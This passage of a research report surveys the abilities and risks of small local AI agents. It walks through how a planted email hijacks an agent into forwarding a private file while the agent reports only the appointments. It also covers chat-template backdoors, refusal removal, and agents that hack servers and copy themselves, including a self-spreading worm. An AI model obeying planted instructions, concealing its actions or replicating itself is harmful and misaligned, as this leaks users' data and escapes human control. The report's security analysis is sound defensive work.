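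Software partly made up for missing knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the smallest model scored 4% alone and 8% with web search. EffGen, which helps the model phrase its searches and retry when they fail, raised this to 40%. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 38% with plain web search. The scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests the test had only about 50 questions, but chance could hardly explain a rise from 8% to 40%.

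Srivastava and colleagues also examined 600 failures. Agents recovered from 70–87% of tool errors, such as a badly formatted call, but from only 50–60% of reasoning errors, such as misunderstanding the task.

### Several small agents against one large model

Another idea is to divide the work among several small models. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a system with a single 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that uses the tools directly. In the system, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model plans the work and assigns it to three helpers of the same size: one searches the web, one writes and runs code, and one reads files. A shared memory stores short summaries of the results. Both the system and the single model plan with written reasoning.

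| Test | 8B planner with helpers | Single 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| MuSiQue (questions that need several facts) | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The small system roughly matched the large model but did not clearly beat it. It won only on AIME, where its ten-point lead amounts to six of 60 problems and could be luck. The helpers cannot explain the lead, because the planner made no tool calls on AIME when it used written reasoning. The shared memory may explain it, since the system scored only 36.7% without that memory.

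Tools sometimes made the models worse. Without written reasoning, direct access to tools lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's GPQA score from 44.9% to 39.9% and the larger model's from 53.5% to 47.0%. In some cases, a wrong search result replaced a correct answer the model could have given from memory. In others, the search found nothing, and the model responded that it had too little information, though it could have answered without the search. Srivastava and colleagues saw a similar effect on a science test. Two common harnesses with a retrieval tool lowered the smallest model's score from 67% to 59% and 54%, but one of them left the largest model's score almost unchanged.

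Written reasoning helped most in the planner. On one question about an online video, the planner without reasoning called a nonexistent video tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With reasoning, it found the answer in a single web search. Reasoning in the helpers brought much smaller gains and slightly lowered the GPQA score. It also added 6.1 seconds per question, while reasoning in the planner added only 0.6 seconds because it led to fewer tool calls. Sometimes the planner reasoned too much, working out an answer without checking it or deciding that a source was unavailable without trying to open it.

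Żywot and colleagues' results support the claim that it matters whether the planner reasons. They give weaker support to the paper's broader conclusion, that the planner's capacity limits the system. The size of the helpers made almost no difference on GAIA, where an 8-billion-parameter planner scored 23.0% with 1.7-billion-parameter helpers and 23.6% with 32-billion-parameter ones. A larger planner brought moderate gains, but switching on reasoning in the 8-billion-parameter planner brought larger ones. When the helpers reasoned as well, a system built entirely from 32-billion-parameter models scored 23.6%, slightly below the 24.8% scored by one built from 8-billion-parameter models.

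### Is size the limit?

Factual knowledge is the strongest case for a limit set by size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) explains why with the example of a founding year. If it could be any year from 1500 to 2025, storing the right one takes about 9 bits, and a model can't work it out from other facts by reasoning. A smaller model can store fewer such facts. The paper describes a log-linear relationship, in which each doubling of the parameter count adds roughly the same number of stored facts. Artificial Analysis came to a similar conclusion from its own knowledge test.

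Small size is less clearly the cause of poor planning, because large models have trouble with it too. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) gave leading reasoning models simplified Sokoban puzzles, where the player pushes boxes to marked squares. The models did worse once a solution needed more than 25 moves, and giving them planning software helped only modestly. Monti and colleagues suspect a limit in the models' architecture. That may be true of planning many moves ahead without feedback, but the findings are weak evidence about agents that see the result of each action. Some of these agents now complete software tasks that take people many hours.

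*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) attributes the problem to step-by-step reasoning, which picks the action that looks best at the moment and commits to it too early. The paper argues that looking even one step ahead avoids some of these mistakes. A harness could add this lookahead to a small model as well, but each option it explores would require extra runs of the model, and home computers are slow.

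Larger models tend to do better on longer tasks, but not always. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) scored ten models from 0 to 1 on long and very long tasks with a simple agent loop. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.09, Qwen3 32B scored 0.59, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 0.71, and the far larger DeepSeek V3 scored 0.90. Adding a memory for notes helped none of the ten and lowered the Mistral model's score to 0.58. The shared memory in Żywot's system had mixed effects, and removing it raised the score on MuSiQue from 14% to 18%.

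For repetitive work with a known procedure, the evidence suggests that training and software can make up for small size. Gemma's improvement from 5% to 99% on anomaly detection shows that 26 billion parameters are enough for that task. AgenticQwen's results suggest that small models can also handle the branching decisions they often get wrong. But these improvements relied on larger models, which supplied the probabilities, the exercises or the plan. Small models may therefore gain an ability soon after a larger model has it, at least where someone works to transfer it, but they are less likely to gain it first.

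Two weaknesses remain despite all these remedies. Small models cannot recall many rare facts, and search tools only partly make up for this. They are also clearly weaker on varied work for which nobody has supplied a procedure. In website management, where the agent has to find its own way through a shop's administration pages, Gemma was still 31 points behind Gemini with an adapted harness. Some of that gap may come from the choice of tasks, since Yang and colleagues kept only those that a frontier model could solve. Small models may also be poor at coordinating other agents. Yang and colleagues' optimizer could have given them helper agents, but it never found a way to do so that improved the results.

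## Mistakes, privacy leaks and hijacked instructions in local agents

When an agent fails at a task, it usually just wastes its user's time. But it can also delete the wrong folder, send private information to the wrong person, or obey an instruction that a stranger hid in an email.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Albayaydh and colleagues cite research that describes valid tool calls with the wrong content as "functional hallucinations", because the model makes up an action instead of a fact. The action takes effect at once, whereas a made-up fact does harm only if someone relies on it.

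The harm from a mistake depends largely on whether the user can reverse it. A calendar entry in the wrong month takes seconds to correct if the user notices it in time. A deleted folder may still exist in a backup, but the user cannot take back an email once the recipient has read it.

Meta says it trained Muse Glimmer to ask for confirmation before irreversible actions, but its scorecard includes no test of how often the model does so. Ordinary task scores can't replace such a test, because a failed run could mean that the agent gave up or that it damaged files.

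### A planted message in the agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to collect the week's appointments from their email. The agent can read the inbox, open files and send messages. One email looks like a confirmation from a clinic but contains an instruction to forward a private document to some address.

The harness fetches the emails and adds their text to the context. The user's request and the stranger's instruction are now in the same sequence of tokens. The harness can put markers around outside text, and Meta's training examples for OpenClaw do this, with a security notice above the text. But the markers are tokens too, and they help only if the model has learned to treat what they enclose as information rather than instructions.

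On its next run, the model may extract only the date of the appointment, or it may also warn the user about the odd instruction. If it follows the instruction, it produces a call to open the document. The harness runs the call because the user has allowed the agent to read files, and the document enters the context. On the following run, the model produces a call to email the document. Some harnesses ask the user for approval before sending it. Otherwise the email goes out, and the agent's final message may mention only the appointments. If the agent keeps notes for later sessions, it may copy the planted instruction into them and read it again the next day.

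Such messages already exist outside laboratories. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested models in 5,200 runs on injections from real web pages. When the harness reduced the page to plain text, small models followed the planted instruction 8.0% of the time, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for other groups of models. Attacks succeeded less often when models received the page's original code, but in many cases only because the model failed to produce usable output.

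### Attack success and privacy violations in Meta's tests

*Muse Glimmer 30B* gives results for injection and privacy. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful injection attacks (lower is better) | 28.4 | 25.6 | 40.3 |
| User's task completed under attack | 94.2 | 90.8 | 92.7 |
| Privacy violations (lower is better) | 26.4 | 12.1 | 53.4 |
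| Necessary information shared | 64.8 | 53.0 | 66.9 |

The first two rows come from Siren AgentDojo, Meta's version of the AgentDojo benchmark. It combines 97 ordinary tasks with 35 malicious ones to make 949 scenarios. *SecOPD* (2026), which uses the original benchmark, counts 560 of its 949 scenarios in an office workspace and the rest in banking, travel and the chat program Slack. In Meta's version, Claude Opus 4.6 plays the attacker and rewrites the planted message after each failure until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. Meta's table labels the result as success within five tries, but its appendix allows up to six.

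The 28.4% figure means that a skilled and persistent attacker succeeded within five tries in about 270 of the 949 scenarios. The chance that any single message works is much lower. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 6.5%. The gap between Muse Glimmer and Gemma is small enough to be luck, but Qwen trails both by at least 12 points, which is too much for luck to explain.

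An attack can succeed even when the agent finishes the user's task, and the high completion rates suggest this happens often. The user then sees a finished task and has no obvious reason to check what else the agent did.

The privacy rows come from CIMemories, a benchmark of invented people, each with more than 100 personal details about matters such as health, money and relationships. The model writes messages on a person's behalf, for example to a doctor. The same detail may be necessary for one message and inappropriate for another. The violation rate measures how much inappropriate information the model reveals, and coverage measures how much of the necessary information it includes.

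Gemma had by far the fewest violations, but it also left out nearly half of the necessary information. Violations alone are a poor measure, because a model that revealed nothing would have none and be useless. Subtracting the violation rate from coverage, the share of necessary information included, roughly measures how well a model distinguishes what it should share from what it should withhold. A model that shared details at random would score about zero. Gemma scores 41, Muse Glimmer 38 and Qwen 14. By this measure, Gemma is about as good as Muse Glimmer at judging what to share, but it shares less. The scores are only rough because the benchmark may not count the two rates in the same way.

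Four of the seven people who wrote CIMemories are also core contributors to Muse Glimmer, and Meta ran the tests itself. Outsiders may find the tests hard to repeat, because *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that a large part of the public dataset lacks labels.

### Why models of similar size differ

Training is the most likely explanation. To teach Muse Glimmer discretion, Meta gave its larger model, Muse Spark, detailed privacy instructions and recorded how it handled messages. Meta discarded records in which Muse Spark shared too much, left out something necessary or failed at the task. It then removed the instructions and trained Muse Glimmer on the remaining records, so that it would behave this way without being told. Reinforcement learning later penalised oversharing. Meta trained the model against prompt injection in a similar way, penalising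 it for carrying out the attacker's action and rewarding it for finishing the user's task.

Meta publishes no scores from before this training, so its effect is unknown. *It Takes Two* (2026) compares a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters before and after privacy training. Before the training, the model at some point leaked about 26% of the details it should have withheld over 48 successive tasks. Afterward, it leaked less than 5%.

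*Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that retraining can also destroy a model's ability to judge what to keep private, even when the training examples look harmless. For instance, a model trained to be more helpful might mention a family inheritance dispute in a visa application. Hobbyists publish many retrained local models, and may have unknowingly removed this protection from some of them.

Longer reasoning does not reliably reduce these failures. Muse Glimmer's violations on CIMemories fell from 33.4% at the lowest reasoning setting to 25.5% at the highest. On PrivacyLens, another privacy test, its leakage fell from 59.6% to 49.2% at the high setting but returned to 59.6% at the highest. Injection attacks succeeded 27.8% to 29.9% of the time across all settings.

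### Do larger models resist injection better?

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), attacks hidden in documents succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. Size may not explain the whole gap, because the models come from different companies and also differ in age and training. *AutoPI* (2026) found a much smaller gap between newer models. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% against Anthropic's Haiku 5.5.

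Size could work in either direction. *CoDeL* (2026) suggests that larger models might notice sooner that something is wrong, but might also be easier to persuade because they follow instructions better. Larger models are also more competent at carrying out whatever they accept. A simple formula combines these effects:

attack success = (1 − r) × c

where r is the chance that the model rejects the planted instruction and c is the chance that it manages to carry it out otherwise. Suppose a small model has r = 0.2 and c = 0.3, a medium one 0.4 and 0.8, and a large one 0.8 and 0.95. Attacks then succeed 24%, 48% and 19% of the time. With these invented numbers, the medium model is the most dangerous, and a study that tested only the two smaller models would conclude that size makes things worse.

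Researchers compare models within a family to isolate the effect of size. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on 40 command-line tasks with instructions planted in files and other material. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) used single prompts without an agent loop. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models pick the most relevant of four documents, one of which contained text meant to change the model's criteria. The table shows attack success rates.

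| Study | Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3 | 3B: 29.9% | 8B: 22.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 12B: 18.7% | 27B: 13.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | 14B: 20.9% | 32B: 25.7% |
| *Readable Before Actionable* | Qwen2.5 | 7B: 47.0% | 14B at 4 bits: 42.5% |
| Yin and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 12B: 89.1% | 27B: 90.5% |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3 | 8B: 83.8% | 32B: 96.3% |

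Yin and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more vulnerable. This attack succeeded only 0.4% of the time against the smallest Gemma model they tested, which has 1 billion parameters. But even without an attack, that model ranked documents far worse than a conventional search program, so the attack probably failed because the model barely used the text. The task also contains little that a model could detect as suspicious, since picking a document is harmless. The link between size and vulnerability was less consistent for a blunter attack, which told the model directly which document to choose. With two documents to choose from, the smallest Qwen3 model was the most vulnerable of its family.

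The command-line tests are the closest to how a home agent works. In those tests, the larger model was safer in two of the three families, which slightly favours the idea that larger models recognise attacks better. But model family matters at least as much as size, since Gemma 3 12B resisted attacks better than Qwen2.5 32B. All the models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may not hold for newer ones.

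There is also some evidence that competence makes attacks more effective. GPT-5 followed planted instructions in 26.3% of runs, more often than either Gemma model, and still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. It often treated the planted instruction as a necessary step in the user's task. When GPT-5 tried to follow a planted instruction, it seems to have succeeded in carrying it out. Automatic checks found concrete traces of a successful attack in 25.8% of its runs, almost as many as the language model judge flagged. For the smallest Llama model, the judge flagged 29.9% of runs, but the checks found traces in only 16.2%. The two methods do not always catch the same runs, so this comparison is only suggestive.

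Deliberate training seems to matter more than either effect. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that Gemini's general abilities improved dramatically, but its resistance did not improve as much. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Model family and training predicted these rates better than capability did.

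Some attacks are hard to recognise because they stay close to what the user asked for. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) planted text to steer agents toward a wrong result for the user's own task. A false appointment time in the clinic's email would be one example. Within three tries, such attacks succeeded in 32.4% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.5% against Claude Opus 5, compared with 2.3% and 1.5% for attacks with an unrelated goal. An email with a wrong time looks like any other email, so a better model may not be able to detect the false time without a second source.

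### Flaws in the harness and failures of the model

If a harness clearly labels an email as outside content and the model still follows instructions in it, the model has failed. If the harness presents the email as the user's own words, or lets the agent send files without permission, the fault is in the harness, and a better model may not help.

A downloaded model file usually includes a chat template, a short program that arranges instructions, messages and tool results into the text the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that someone can publish a copy of a model with the same weights but a template altered to add hidden instructions under certain conditions. The model has little chance of distinguishing these from legitimate instructions, because they arrive in the same form. In one test, Qwen3-4B followed them 65% of the time and Qwen3-8B every time.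 In a test with agent tasks, however, Qwen3-8B followed them only 19% of the time. When it didn't, the reason was often that its written reasoning stayed on the user's request.

The same attack can also work in one harness and fail in another. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 cases in which an attack had succeeded in a bare command-line harness and repeated them in two commercial coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 succeeded again. This overstates the protection from the new harnesses, because some attacks would also have failed if repeated in the original one. GPT-4o-mini, which accounted for over half of the cases, also completed only 14% to 20% of the user's tasks in the new harnesses, so attacks on it may have failed because it struggled to carry out any instructions there.

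A home user can add a defence without changing the model's weights. On a set of especially effective attacks, explicit warnings in the agent's instructions cut the attacks' average success rate across five models from 58.2% to 14.3%. Separate guard models, which screen text for attacks, only reduced it to about 44%. But the warnings also lowered Gemma 3 12B's task completion rate by 16.9 percentage points. In *CT0* (2026), a guard reduced successful attacks from 16 of 64 to 4, but it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 23 of 32 to 13. Someone whose agent fails that often may well switch the guard off.

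All these results come from tests, and none of the studies documents a 2026 incident in which a locally hosted agent harmed its owner. This is weak evidence that such incidents are rare, because no company keeps records of what agents do on home computers, and an owner whose agent finished the job may never find out that it also leaked a file.

### How permissions change the harm

The expected harm from an agent's mistakes over a year is

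expected harm = number of actions × error rate × average harm per error

Suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions a year and gets 2% of them wrong, making 20 errors. Its owner then switches to a model with a 1% error rate and trusts it with 10,000 actions a year. The new agent makes 100 errors a year, five times as many as before, though the owner may accept this because it does ten times as much work. To keep the total at 20, the error rate would have had to fall to 0.2%.

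Wider permissions also raise the harm per error. If the old agent could only edit the calendar, an average error might cost $2 to fix. If the new one can also pay bills, the average might be $20. The expected annual cost then rises from $40 to $2,000, even though the model is twice as reliable.

Approval requests can limit the damage if there are few enough. Asking about all 10,000 actions a year would mean 27 requests a day, and Mozilla's figures suggest that people would soon approve nearly everything by default. If only 5% of the actions are irreversible, asking about just those would mean one or two requests a day, which a user might read. At an error rate of 1%, five of these 500 actions would be wrong, and a user who caught four would be left with one irreversible mistake a year.

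Vague requests increase the risk from attackers. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted AgentDojo's banking tasks by how much the user left for the agent to decide. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7% of the most open tasks and 13.9% of the fully specified ones. When an agent has to read a document to learn what to do, it is already taking instructions from that document, which probably makes a planted instruction harder to recognize.

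The formula for mistakes does not fully apply to attacks, because attackers choose their targets and can reuse a message that works. They can download a local model's weights and test messages in private as often as they like. If a company that hosts its own model discovers an attack message that works, it can retrain the model or filter traffic for all its users at once, but on home computers the vulnerable weights stay in use until each owner replaces them.

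## Hacking and self-copying by agents that run on downloadable models

The owner of a local agent can also be the attacker, and then no provider can step in. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that when Anthropic discovered people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it could ban their accounts because it runs the model itself.

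A local model's trained refusals offer little protection. An attacker can remove them by retraining the model, or suppress them by editing the weights directly, a method known as abliteration. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards of open-weight models "effectively meaningless". The remaining protection is the model's limited capability, which several research teams measured in 2026 by telling agents to attack machines in closed test networks.

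### Palisade's self-copying test

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, 2026) tested whether an agent could break into another computer and install a working copy of itself there. A full copy consisted of the weights, the software to run them, the harness and the instructions, and an attempt succeeded if the copy responded to a test request. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack, a web server they had built with one easy flaw and no defences. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University had reported self-copying by open-weight models in 2024, and a 70% success rate with Qwen2.5-32B in 2025, but their agents did not have to break into another computer first.

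| Model | Attempts | Refusals | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 81% | 72% |

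The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Air and colleagues emphasize the success rates that exclude refusals. Those are the right figures for open-weight models, because an attacker can remove their refusals. But they overstate how useful GPT-5.4 is as a hacking tool, since it refused more than half the time and OpenAI can close accounts.

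Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell to 9% when copies of it attacked a second set of targets, and to 6% on a third set. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single prompt and without human help. This was one successful run, so it does not show how often such a chain would work. In a separate test where each copy had to launch the next attack itself, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

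### Why the smaller Qwen did better

Qwen3.6-27B scored 33%, compared with 19% for Qwen3.5-122B, which has more than four times as many parameters. The gap could be due to chance, because each figure rests on fewer than 50 runs. The two models also used different harnesses. Qwen3.5-122B needs more memory, but it does less computation per token, because it uses only 10 billion of its parameters for each token, while Qwen3.6-27B is dense and uses all 27 billion.

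The larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, broke in slightly more often than Qwen3.6-27B, in 64% of runs compared with 58%, but fell behind afterwards. Both models were supposed to hand the copying over to a second agent to save context. Qwen3.5-122B did this in only half the runs in which it had broken in, while Qwen3.6-27B did it in 27 of 28.

Two other models in the table, Qwen3.5-35B and its successor Qwen3.6-35B, make a cleaner comparison because they have the same number of parameters and ran in the same harness on the same kind of card. The older model managed to break in 36% of the time and never produced a working copy, while the newer one managed it 81% of the time and produced four working copies. A model's generation therefore seems to predict success on this test better than its size does.

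Claude improved even faster, from 6% with Opus 4 in May 2025 to 16% with Opus 4.5 and 81% with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Opus 4 had already broken in on every run but rarely got the copy to work, so most of the later improvement was in moving large files and setting up software on an unfamiliar machine. Developers train models in these skills for honest users, and could hardly omit them without making the models worse at ordinary work.

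### From one copy to many

A single copy is a modest achievement for an attacker. For copies to multiply, each must on average produce more than one new copy before someone shuts it down:

new copies per copy = suitable targets attacked × success rate

At a success rate of 33%, a copy has to attack more than three suitable machines, and at 6% it has to attack at least 17. Palisade's researchers supplied the targets, so their test measures only the success rate. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, because a target must be reachable and vulnerable and have a graphics processor that can run the model.

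Palisade also published a simulator that assumes unlimited targets. In it, Opus 4.6 produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the researchers call this an upper limit and say hardened defences would stop most real attempts immediately.

Qwen3.6-27B ran on one A100, a data-centre card with 80 GB of memory. Air and colleagues note that the model is small enough for the best gaming cards, but they did not test it on one. A compressed copy on a 32 GB card would have less room for context, and some of the failed runs had already used up the context available on the A100.

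### A worm on a simulated company network

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. WannaCry, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, could only exploit flaws its makers had chosen in advance, so patching those flaws stopped it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to devise an attack for each machine it targets. Their preprint, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, is still under peer review.

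The researchers' test network had 33 virtual machines standing in for a company's servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. They planted at least one flaw in each. They used an open-weight model from 2025, which they do not name, and compressed it to fit on a single 80 GB card without retraining it. A model that size may be too large for any gaming card, though a laptop with 128 GB of memory could hold it.

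The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average, it took full control of 23.1 machines and spread to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached a seventh generation.

Most individual attacks failed. In 954 attempts, the agent identified the flaw 785 times, took control 346 times and installed a copy 306 times, an overall success rate of 32%. Guan and colleagues' 44% success rate for taking control counts only attempts in which the agent had found the flaw. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives an overall rate of about 37% in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*, because he multiplies stage rates that partly weight every machine equally, regardless of how many attempts it took. The worm still reached most of the network because other copies returned to machines where one had failed. It took about five days to reach half of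 the network.

The agents sometimes rewrote their own code, so the researchers inspected each machine directly instead of relying on the agents' logs, which makes the counts more trustworthy.

### What the worm study simulated

In a real outbreak, the worm would have to run its model on stolen graphics processors. Guan and colleagues had only 30 graphics processors for all their experiments, so every copy in the main test used a shared pool. Taking over one of the five machines that were supposed to have a graphics processor therefore gave the worm no extra computing power. In a separate test of whether the worm could use stolen processors, it set up its own model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker who starts with one machine.

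The network was also easier to attack than a real one. Every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other, and none ran security software that might have stopped an intruder. Internet access was simulated too, with a store of files that the worm could download.

Much of the agent's success at copying itself depended on its harness. At first the agent kept making errors when it tried to install itself, so the researchers gave it ready-made tools for copying. With these tools, 88% of the attempts that had gained control ended in a working copy, which shows little about what the model could have done alone. Palisade's agents, by contrast, had only general-purpose harnesses and had to work out the copying themselves.

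The harness could also make up for knowledge the model lacked. Three of the machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. When given published information about these flaws, the agent took control of the machines in 41 of 67 attempts. An agent running on a model downloaded last year can therefore exploit flaws discovered this year, as long as its user keeps supplying the harness with new information.

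### An 8-billion-parameter model that could not recover

*Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, that runs on an ordinary laptop. The target was a practice machine that teachers have used since 2010 because it is full of known flaws. A control program scanned the machine, ranked its services by how promising they looked and passed the list to the model, which had to gain access to each one.

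The model completed 6 of 55 tasks over three runs, or 10.9%. It succeeded with the same two services in every run and failed with all the others. For those two services, the scan pointed to one obvious action. Where the model had to infer the next step, it invented commands, misread results and lost track of longer plans. After the control program reported that an approach had failed, the model often issued the same command in slightly different words.

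The model may have contributed nothing even to the successes. The control program had ranked the easiest service first, and You and colleagues did not test how far the program would get without a model. Instructions for attacking this practice machine are also widely available online, so the model may have memorized them. You and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

They argue that a success rate of one in ten can still be dangerous, because repeating an attack costs almost nothing. But their agent failed at the same tasks each time, so attacking the same machine again would not have helped. An attacker would have to try many machines and hope some had the easiest flaws, which conventional malware can already exploit.

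### Is reasoning or the harness the limit?

You et al. say the limiting factor is reasoning, while Guan et al. say it is the design of the harness. Each team tested one model in one harness, so neither can separate the effects of the two.

The worm's harness forced the agent to drop an approach after repeated failures. The control program in the smaller study also detected repetition and prompted the model to change course, but the model often could not produce an alternative. A harness may do little to help a model below a certain level of ability, although the two harnesses differ in too many ways to be sure. The worm was also limited by its model. In 288 of the 439 attempts that failed after the agent had found the flaw, the agent had chosen a suitable approach but written faulty code or used a tool incorrectly.

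Palisade's comparison of the two 35-billion-parameter Qwen models is the best evidence that better models help. With the same harness, the newer model broke in more than twice as often as the older one. The worm's results suggest that a specialised harness can also get a good deal more out of a given model. An attacker with a local model can improve both the model and the harness.

### Copying onto household devices

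In October 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether a model could spread among cheap consumer devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the results. Qwen3.5-9B set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware. Anthropic also split Gemma 4 26B across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together, the boxes generated 0.39 tokens per second, so an 11,000-token response would take almost eight hours.

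A further test required an agent to spread across eight simulated devices. Of the open-weight models Anthropic tested, only GLM-5.2 could do this without help. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, which would take up 372 GB even at 4 bits each, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the devices. It did not copy itself, and the model it installed could not have continued the attack.

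The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that Palisade tested copied itself in a third of its runs, but onto servers with data-centre GPUs. Neither test shows that a model small enough to run on household devices can spread among them.

In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who studies computer worms at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects that Anthropic's network was simulated and the break-in was trivial. He expects AI to take over the work people now do to adapt malware to new devices, which would make attacks cheaper but not fundamentally different. In AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), another researcher, Varun Chandrasekaran, cautions that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's work.

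### Planted flaws, visible traffic and absent defenders

Outside experts raised similar doubts about Palisade's study. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the consultant Jeff Watkins says the researchers ordered an agent to perform fairly standard intrusion tasks against very vulnerable machines. Air and colleagues agree that the flaws were easy to exploit and that real servers rarely have login details where their agents found them. However, they argue that the same classes of flaw are common in real software, and that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in. This is a fair defence of the copying results, but the overall success rates depend on both the break-in and the copying, and would be lower against real servers.

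Critics also say that a defender would notice the traffic. The files for Qwen3.5-122B total about 119 GB. Air and colleagues answer that large model transfers are routine at companies that run AI, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes while the median company needs ten days to detect an intruder. But the ten-day figure covers all kinds of intrusion, many of them much quieter than this one, so it is weak evidence of how long a 119 GB transfer would go unnoticed. The objection is weaker for smaller models. A 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B takes up 15 GB, less than many video games. Anthropic's researchers still expect transfers of several gigabytes to stand out on household devices, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*.

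The lack of a capable defender is harder to answer. Guan and colleagues say they deliberately left out any means of concealment to avoid building usable malware, and argue that a future attacker could direct the model's abilities toward evasion. That may be true, but nobody has tested it, and evasion would be one more thing for a fragile agent to get wrong. The worm also needed five days to take over half of an undefended network, which is slow enough for people to respond, and dividing the network into isolated parts would slow it further.

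Defenders can use local models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the analysis as hacking and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead.

### What criminals are known to use

Most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. In one espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, an agent based on Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Biasini (2026) reports in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* that Cisco's security researchers at Talos have collected logs from attackers' own computers. But these logs also came from programs such as Claude Code and Codex, and record the use of AI in the cloud.

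The evidence on open-weight models is less direct. The security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026 and saw a sharp rise in mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek. Some members ranked models by how readily they comply, and others removed the refusals themselves. These posts show interest, and some are advertising. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) adds that criminals can run these models on rented servers, where no AI provider checks their requests. It also describes a hacking tool whose seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify. That tool runs on stolen access to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, so an attacker can avoid paying a provider without using a local model.

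Chainalysis, which analyzes cryptocurrency transactions, makes the stronger claim that open models are driving a rise in attacks that use blockchains. Haldane's *Open-source AI fuels 440% surge in hackers using blockchains in attacks* reports that cases of malware instructions hidden on blockchains rose from two a day to eleven after powerful Chinese open models came out in mid-2025. The timing is consistent with that claim, but many other things changed in the same period, and no one can tell from a transaction whether a model wrote the code, or which one. State-backed groups, including some linked to North Korea and Iran, account for most of these cases.

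In 2025, the security company ESET reported PromptLock, ransomware that used a locally hosted open-weight model to write its attack scripts. Investigators later traced it to an academic experiment, according to You et al. O'Reilly, a malware expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, knew of nobody who had used a local language model for self-copying malware outside a laboratory.

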